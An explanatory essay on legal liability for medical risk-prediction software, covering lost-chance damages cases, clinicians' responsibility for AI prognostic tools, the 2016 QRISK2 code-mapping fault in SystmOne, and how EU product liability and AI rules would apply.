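In 1994, Malcolm Gregg showed his doctor a lump under his left arm. The doctor told him it was harmless and did not refer him to a hospital. The lump was a cancer of the lymphatic system, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. Based on statistics from other patients, his chance of surviving ten years was 42% with prompt treatment and 25% after the delay. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected his claim by three votes to two. With a 42% chance, Gregg would probably not have survived ten years even with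 prompt treatment, so he could not prove that the delay had deprived him of those years.

Gregg also argued that the lost 17 percentage points were a harm in themselves. Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, replied that the course of the disease had a definite cause, even if medicine could not identify it. He said that prompt treatment would either have saved Gregg or not, and Gregg had to prove that it would have. Hoffmann added that paying for lost chances would have enormous consequences for insurers and the NHS, so the decision belonged to Parliament.

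Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought it "irrational and indefensible" to compensate a patient who loses a 55% chance of recovery but not one who loses a 45% chance. He thought this would make a doctor's duty to the second patient empty. Clients can recover damages from a solicitor whose negligence deprives them of the chance to bring a lawsuit, and Nicholls saw no reason to value health less than money.

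Nicholls acknowledged that statistics could not show whether Gregg belonged with the 42 survivors or the 58 others. This is the reference class problem again, and the majority's approach also faces it, because the claim failed on a 42% figure, below the required 50%, that came from the same statistics.

Prediction models make that cut-off more troubling. Suppose George's family sues over the wrong estimate, and he had no real chance of living six months without treatment. One sound model puts his chance of living that long on the new drug at 55%, and another puts it at 45%. His family can prove that the bad advice shortened his life under the first model, but they get nothing for it under the second. In the ovarian tumour study, equally careful modelling choices often produced differences of that size, so a case like this could depend on which model the expert witness used.

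Many American states compensate a lost chance. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama complained of stomach trouble to his doctor in Massachusetts for almost four years before tests found stomach cancer, and he died within months. A jury decided that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was first negligent. It valued his death at $875,000 and awarded his family 37.5% of that, or $328,125, for the lost chance. In 2008, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld this approach in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* and noted that a growing majority of the states that had considered the question accepted it in some form. It reasoned that the all-or-nothing rule frees doctors from liability to patients whose chances are already poor.

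The calculation needs care when negligence reduces a chance without eliminating it. A simple method would give a patient like Gregg 17% of full damages, because 42 − 25 = 17. But suppose the patient has died within the ten years. Out of 100 such patients, 58 would have died even with prompt treatment, and 75 die after the delay. If the delay saved nobody, it caused 17 of those 75 deaths:

share of deaths caused by the delay = (75 − 58) ÷ 75 = 23%

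The patient who died is one of the 75, so 23% is the better estimate of the chance that the delay was to blame.

The 50% line matters less when courts award damages for lost chances. If two models disagree by ten percentage points, the award changes by about a tenth of full damages instead of from full damages to none. The exact percentage also becomes worth arguing over in every case. In Matsuyama's trial, one expert put survival at his stage of cancer at 30 to 50%, and the other at 25 to 40%. A well-calibrated model could narrow such a dispute, but each side would have a reason to look for the model that suited it.

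### Answering for an estimate the doctor cannot check

Professional advice puts responsibility for the final decision on the clinician. Matthew Hanna, a pathologist at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, says that prognostic tools do not relieve clinicians of responsibility and that doctors should treat the output as one more piece of data (Kusterbeck, 2025, *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*). The English legal statement is similar. An AI is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. According to Clyde & Co, a professional who does not understand a tool well enough or fails to oversee its output risks a finding of negligence.

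Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, objects that giving physicians final responsibility fits poorly with how modern medicine works. A growing body of research shows that they are badly prepared for it. The experiments on automation bias support the objection, since doctors often could not tell an AI's incorrect recommendations from its correct ones. A legal duty to catch such errors may therefore assign blame for them without preventing them.

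In one invented case that Kusterbeck describes, an AI rates a patient as being at high risk of suicide and recommends holding the patient in a psychiatric ward. Hospital policy leaves the decision to the family doctor, who disagrees with the AI but worries about being sued if the patient is sent home. The mock-jury results suggest that the worry is realistic. This fear could lead doctors to detain patients unnecessarily, because a patient's death after a rejected warning is much more visible than an unneeded hospital stay.

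The objection is strongest for errors inside the model. A doctor in a clinic cannot test calibration, and should not have to answer for a flaw that only an analysis of thousands of records would reveal. But George's oncologist could find out that the estimate covered six months, that it assumed treatment would continue and that the new drug was missing from the data. It is reasonable to hold doctors responsible for checks like these if the hospital gives them the information and the time.

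The hospital is better placed to do the rest. In England, an NHS trust owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate. Clyde & Co explains that a trust using an AI diagnostic tool is therefore unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defect in the tool. It must choose suitable tools and train its staff. The same reasoning should apply to a prognostic model that the trust has made part of its care. Then, if the trust could have found a fault by checking the model against its own records, a patient would not have to prove that an individual doctor should have spotted it.

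Some patients would still go without compensation. An estimate can be badly wrong even if the trust tested the model properly and the doctor had good reason to rely on it. In that case no one at the hospital would have been negligent, and the patient would have to claim against the company that made the model.

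## The QRISK2 fault: who answers when the software is wrong

A careful doctor in a well-run clinic can still give a patient the wrong risk estimate if the software contains an error. In 2016, general practices in England learned that the heart-risk calculator in a widely used record system had been giving some patients wrong scores since 2009. The error was in how the software read patients' records, not in the formula used to calculate the risk.

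### What went wrong

QRISK2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from factors such as age, smoking, ethnic origin and rheumatoid arthritis. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, the paper on its successor, reports that QRISK2 was updated every year. A company called ClinRisk developed the calculator, and another, TPP, built it into SystmOne, the record system in about 2,600 practices.

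A GP could type the patient's details into the calculator or let SystmOne fill them in from the record. In NHS England's letter to the affected practices, *In full*, Geddes explained that only scores based on the record might be wrong. Scores based on details that doctors had typed in themselves were correct, as were those from the QRISK website.

Practices record each diagnosis as a code, so the calculator needs a list of the codes that mean, for example, rheumatoid arthritis. If a code is missing from the list, the calculator treats a patient who has the illness as someone who doesn't. QRISK2 used one coding system and SystmOne another. TPP said that some codes were missing from the tool before it was built into SystmOne, and that mistakes in translating between the two systems made the problem worse, according to Digital Health News' *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*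 (2016). Researchers had validated the QRISK2 formula several times, but the fault was in TPP's version of the calculator.

TPP identified the errors in April 2016, according to Geddes. But *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, a report in the GP magazine Pulse, quotes GP leaders as saying that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before that. In May, the MHRA, which regulates medical devices in the UK, told TPP to disable the calculator. On 9 June, the MHRA (2016) announced that TPP had fixed it. The regulator said that scores could have been too high or too low, and that the overall risk to the affected patients was low.

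TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 per practice. Pulse reported that by 2017 NHS England's figure was closer to 300,000. These are counts of the records practices had to check, and many of those patients had received the right treatment anyway. TPP said most errors were small, but even a small error matters if it moves a patient across a treatment threshold. Neither the MHRA's notice nor NHS England's letter gives the number of patients the fault moved across one. That number would have been hard to produce, because the corrected scores also reflected changes in patients' age and health since the original calculation.

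### A patient on the wrong side of 10%

Since 2014, NICE had recommended that doctors offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to people with a ten-year risk above 10% if lifestyle changes were ineffective or unsuitable. The threshold had previously been 20%.

Maureen, an invented patient, is 60 and has rheumatoid arthritis. In 2015, her GP opens the calculator, which fills itself in from her record but misses the code for her arthritis. It gives her a risk of 9%, so the GP doesn't offer her a statin. Suppose that, in the formula, rheumatoid arthritis multiplies the hazard of a heart attack or stroke by 1.4. Her score should have been:

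1 − (1 − 0.09)^1.4 = 12.4%

If a statin lowers that hazard by a quarter, it would reduce her risk to 1 − (1 − 0.124)^0.75, or 9.5%. Because the code was missing, she was not offered a drug that would prevent about three heart attacks or strokes among 100 people like her over ten years.

After the fault came to light, NHS England asked practices to review four groups of patients, in this order:

1. Patients not on statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, or who had scored below 20% but had a condition that called for statins whatever their score.
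2. Patients not on statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%.
3. Patients on statins whose score had fallen from 10% or more to below 10%.
4. Patients with untreated high blood pressure whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

Maureen is in the second group. Geddes's letter told practices that patients with a clinically significant error needed to know about it, how it had happened, what it meant for their care and what they could do. Her GP could say:

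> "Last year I told you that about 9 out of 100 people like you would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. That was too low, because the computer had left out your arthritis. The right number is about 12 out of 100, and the other 88 wouldn't have one. If all 100 took a statin, about 9 would have a heart attack or stroke instead of 12. I should have been able to offer you a statin last year. Would you like to talk about it now?"

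The third group was harder to advise. Their cholesterol was lower because they were taking statins, so nobody knew what their risk would have been without treatment. The New Zealand model had the same difficulty with blood pressure tablets. NHS England suggested that doctors explain the uncertainty and let patients choose whether to stay on the statin or try stopping it, with a new score every year.

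### Who paid, and for what

Practices had to do much of the work, although they had not caused the fault. Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reports that more than 1,000 practices had not opened the lists of affected patients by the summer. Andrew Green of the British Medical Association's GP committee said it would be "difficult to defend" a practice that did not know who these patients were.

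TPP agreed to pay towards the cost of the reviews. Under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification (TPP) QRISK2 patient assessment programme* (2017), practices could claim £6.50 for each affected patient, which would come to £1.95 million for 300,000 patients. An NHS England spokesperson called this a "settlement", but it covered only the practices' work, with nothing for patients. No court is known to have held anyone liable to a patient for the fault.

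When the fault became public, Grant Ingrams, a GP leader, asked Pulse who would be responsible if a patient with an underestimated risk had since suffered a stroke, or another had suffered a side effect from a statin they didn't need. Under English law, the stroke claim is much harder to win than the side-effect claim.

Suppose Maureen had a heart attack before anyone corrected her score. Among 100 people like her who take no statin, about 12 have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and a statin would have prevented about three of these. The chance that a statin would have prevented hers is therefore about 25%. Under *Gregg v. Scott*, she would need to show a chance of more than 50%, so she would probably lose even if TPP admitted the error. A larger error in her score would hardly help her case, because the 25% depends mainly on how well the drug works. Among 1,000 patients like Maureen,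 the fault could cause about 30 heart attacks and strokes over ten years if nobody corrected it, and none of those patients could prove that theirs was one of the 30.

A patient who took an unnecessary statin and suffered severe muscle damage would have a stronger legal claim. Such damage is rare in people who don't take statins, so the drug would probably be the cause. The patient would still have to prove that someone had been careless and that a correct score would have led to a different choice.

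### What each party could have checked

| | Could have checked | Could not reasonably have checked |
|---|---|---|
| ClinRisk and the model's authors | Whether the formula was calibrated, and whether software companies had test patients with known scores | How each practice's record system stored diagnoses |
| TPP | Whether the calculator gave the same score from a patient's record as from typed details | Whether the formula predicted heart attacks correctly |
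| NHS bodies | Whether every supplier's calculator gave the right scores for the same test patients | Every code in a supplier's software |
| The GP | Whether the details on the screen matched what the GP knew about the patient | Whether the software recognised every relevant code |

TPP had the best chance of finding the fault. It could have created a test patient for every relevant code, run the calculator on the automatically filled fields, and compared the result with the score from details typed in by hand. After the fault emerged, TPP and public bodies took about six weeks to produce new code lists and validate the tool, so a similar check would probably have been feasible in 2009. TPP told Pulse that the calculator was a "third-party, advisory tool". That is a poor defence of the mapping errors, because ClinRisk's formula was correct and GPs can't act sensibly on advice based on the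 wrong facts.

ClinRisk's responsibility depends partly on which codes were missing before TPP integrated the tool and who left them out. In the licence it later attached to the code for QRISK3, the model's successor, ClinRisk warns that others may get "the inputs wrong" and makes the end user responsible for checking that the code gives the same results as the original. This is reasonable for a software company, but a GP has no practical way to run that check.

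The health service had more power than individual practices to insist on testing. William Beeby, another GP leader, told Pulse that QRISK2 was "the tool we've been told to use". Practices can't easily change supplier either. NHS England's *NHS approves new IT system for GPs to help transform care* (2025) says they have largely had a choice of two in recent years. If the NHS recommends a model and approves the systems that run it, it should also test the model in those systems.

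Maureen's GP could have noticed that the arthritis box was empty. It would be harsh to blame a GP for missing that in a short appointment, although a score of 9%, so close to the threshold, was a good reason to look again. Some practices also used the software to search for high-risk patients in bulk, without a doctor looking at each patient's details. GPs had more responsibility once the warnings appeared and the lists arrived.

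### The same fault under the EU's new product liability law

Under product liability law, an injured person can claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly includes software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must incorporate it into national law. Germany's version applies from 9 December 2026 and covers apps and AI systems, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

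Suppose Maureen lives in Germany, and her practice uses a record system launched in 2027 with the same fault. The company that sells the system is liable for a defect in any component it has built in, so Maureen wouldn't need to find out whether the codes went missing before or after the company integrated the calculator. If the calculator itself was defective, she could also claim from its maker.

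She could not claim from researchers who had only published the formula, because information is not a product, according to the directive's introductory notes, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That would protect a volunteer who shared a faulty calculator, but not a company that built it into a system it sold. ClinRisk would have struggled to rely on this exclusion because it kept licensing its development kits after making QRISK2 open source, as Digital Health News' *QRisk2 goes open source* (2010) reports.

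Calling the calculator "advisory" would not protect the company much. Its liability to Maureen stays the same even if her GP also made a mistake, and no contract can exclude it, so a licence like the one in the American *HeartWise* case would not help. The directive allows a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but a comparison with typed details would have revealed this one.

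Maureen would be in a better position than in England, but she would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company does not comply. Once she has established the defect, the court must also presume that it caused her injury if the injury is of a kind "typically consistent" with it. A heart attack after a wrongly low score seems to fit. But the company can try to rebut the presumption by pointing out that about three quarters of such heart attacks would have happened anyway. The directive does not say whether that is enough, so national courts will have to decide.

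The time limits on claims can expire before a ten-year forecast period ends. A patient normally has three years to claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if a latent injury prevented an earlier claim. If the system went on sale in 2027 and Maureen received her score in 2034, a heart attack in 2039 would fall within the forecast period but after the ten-year limit. She would have to argue that her injury had been latent, or that a later update had changed the product so substantially that the ten years started again.

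The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough.

### Device and AI rules

The AI Act regulates how companies build and test AI, but does not itself compensate injured patients. For high-risk systems, which can include medical devices, it requires risk management, automatic logging, human oversight and adequate accuracy. These duties could help a patient like Maureen indirectly, because under the product liability directive a court must presume a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered.

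The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. All of the Act's rules were due to be in force by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment postponed the high-risk duties. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some of them where product safety law already gives equal protection.

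Whether QRISK2 would count as AI is debatable. The Act's definition, as reproduced by Springlex, covers systems that infer from their input "how to generate outputs such as predictions". QRISK2 produces predictions, but it calculates them with a fixed formula. The question doesn't arise under the product liability directive, which covers all software.

In the United States, federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration issued new guidance on this exemption in January 2026. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A calculator that shows its formula and inputs is more likely to meet that condition than an unexplained neural network. But Maureen's GP could have understood the formula perfectly and still missed the empty box, so being able to review a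 recommendation does not guarantee that anyone will catch a wrong input.

The UK regulator, the MHRA, has indicated that QRISK3's algorithms are medical devices and need registration, according to *Calculate QRISK®3 Scores* (2024), a draft NHS specification. The QRISK website says that one version for use in other software is registered as a Class 1 device, the lowest-risk class. Makers can certify such devices themselves, as Medicus did with its GP record system, according to Medicus' *UKCA Marking*. Registration therefore doesn't mean that an outside body has tested how the calculator reads patients' records. NHS England can require such a test when it approves a system. Since June 2025, British rules have required device makers to have a system for monitoring their products after sale.

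Stricter responsibility has a drawback if companies respond by not offering the better model. In 2025, seven years after QRISK3's introduction, GP systems still did not include it. The British Medical Association said this was "apparently because of concerns about funding and liability" (Pulse, *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns*). QRISK2 produced 92% of scores in 2023/24. Doctors who wanted a QRISK3 score had to type 22 facts into a website, which avoids mapping errors but introduces typing errors. In *QRISK3 calculator*, Ardens, which makes add-ons for GP systems, cites the 2016 fault as an example of the risks that led it not to build such a calculator. PHG Foundation's *Risk prediction tools in primary care* (2026) recommends that makers share the liability with others. That could bring better models into use, but patients should not have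 to work out whose share covers their injury.

### Patients with no one to claim from

The new EU directive does not apply in Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the older European directive, makes producers liable for defective goods, but whether software supplied on its own counts as goods is unsettled. A British patient may therefore have to prove negligence, and the doctor or the NHS is the easiest to sue. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, has warned that current rules may leave both responsible for AI systems they did not build, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. If neither was careless, the patient can sue only the software company, and the 50% rule still applies to that claim.

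Some patients in the EU will also remain under the old law, because it continues to apply to products already on the market before 9 December 2026 and practices can keep a record system for many years. The new directive treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, but an ordinary update may not bring an old system under the new rules.

Other patients may have no claim because the software is not legally defective. QRISK3 takes account of lupus, an immune disease that raises the risk of heart attacks, but QRISK2 does not. A woman with lupus could score 9% on QRISK2 and 12% on QRISK3, the same difference that the missing code made for Maureen. If her doctor's system offers only QRISK2 and it works as designed, she may miss the same drug and have a heart attack, as Maureen did. Under the EU directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists,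 so she would need some other ground, such as a failure to warn doctors that the score omits lupus.

The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people injured by defective products when nobody can be held liable or the company no longer exists. Such a scheme could help a patient if the company that made the software had gone bankrupt, but the woman with lupus would still have to show that QRISK2 was defective.
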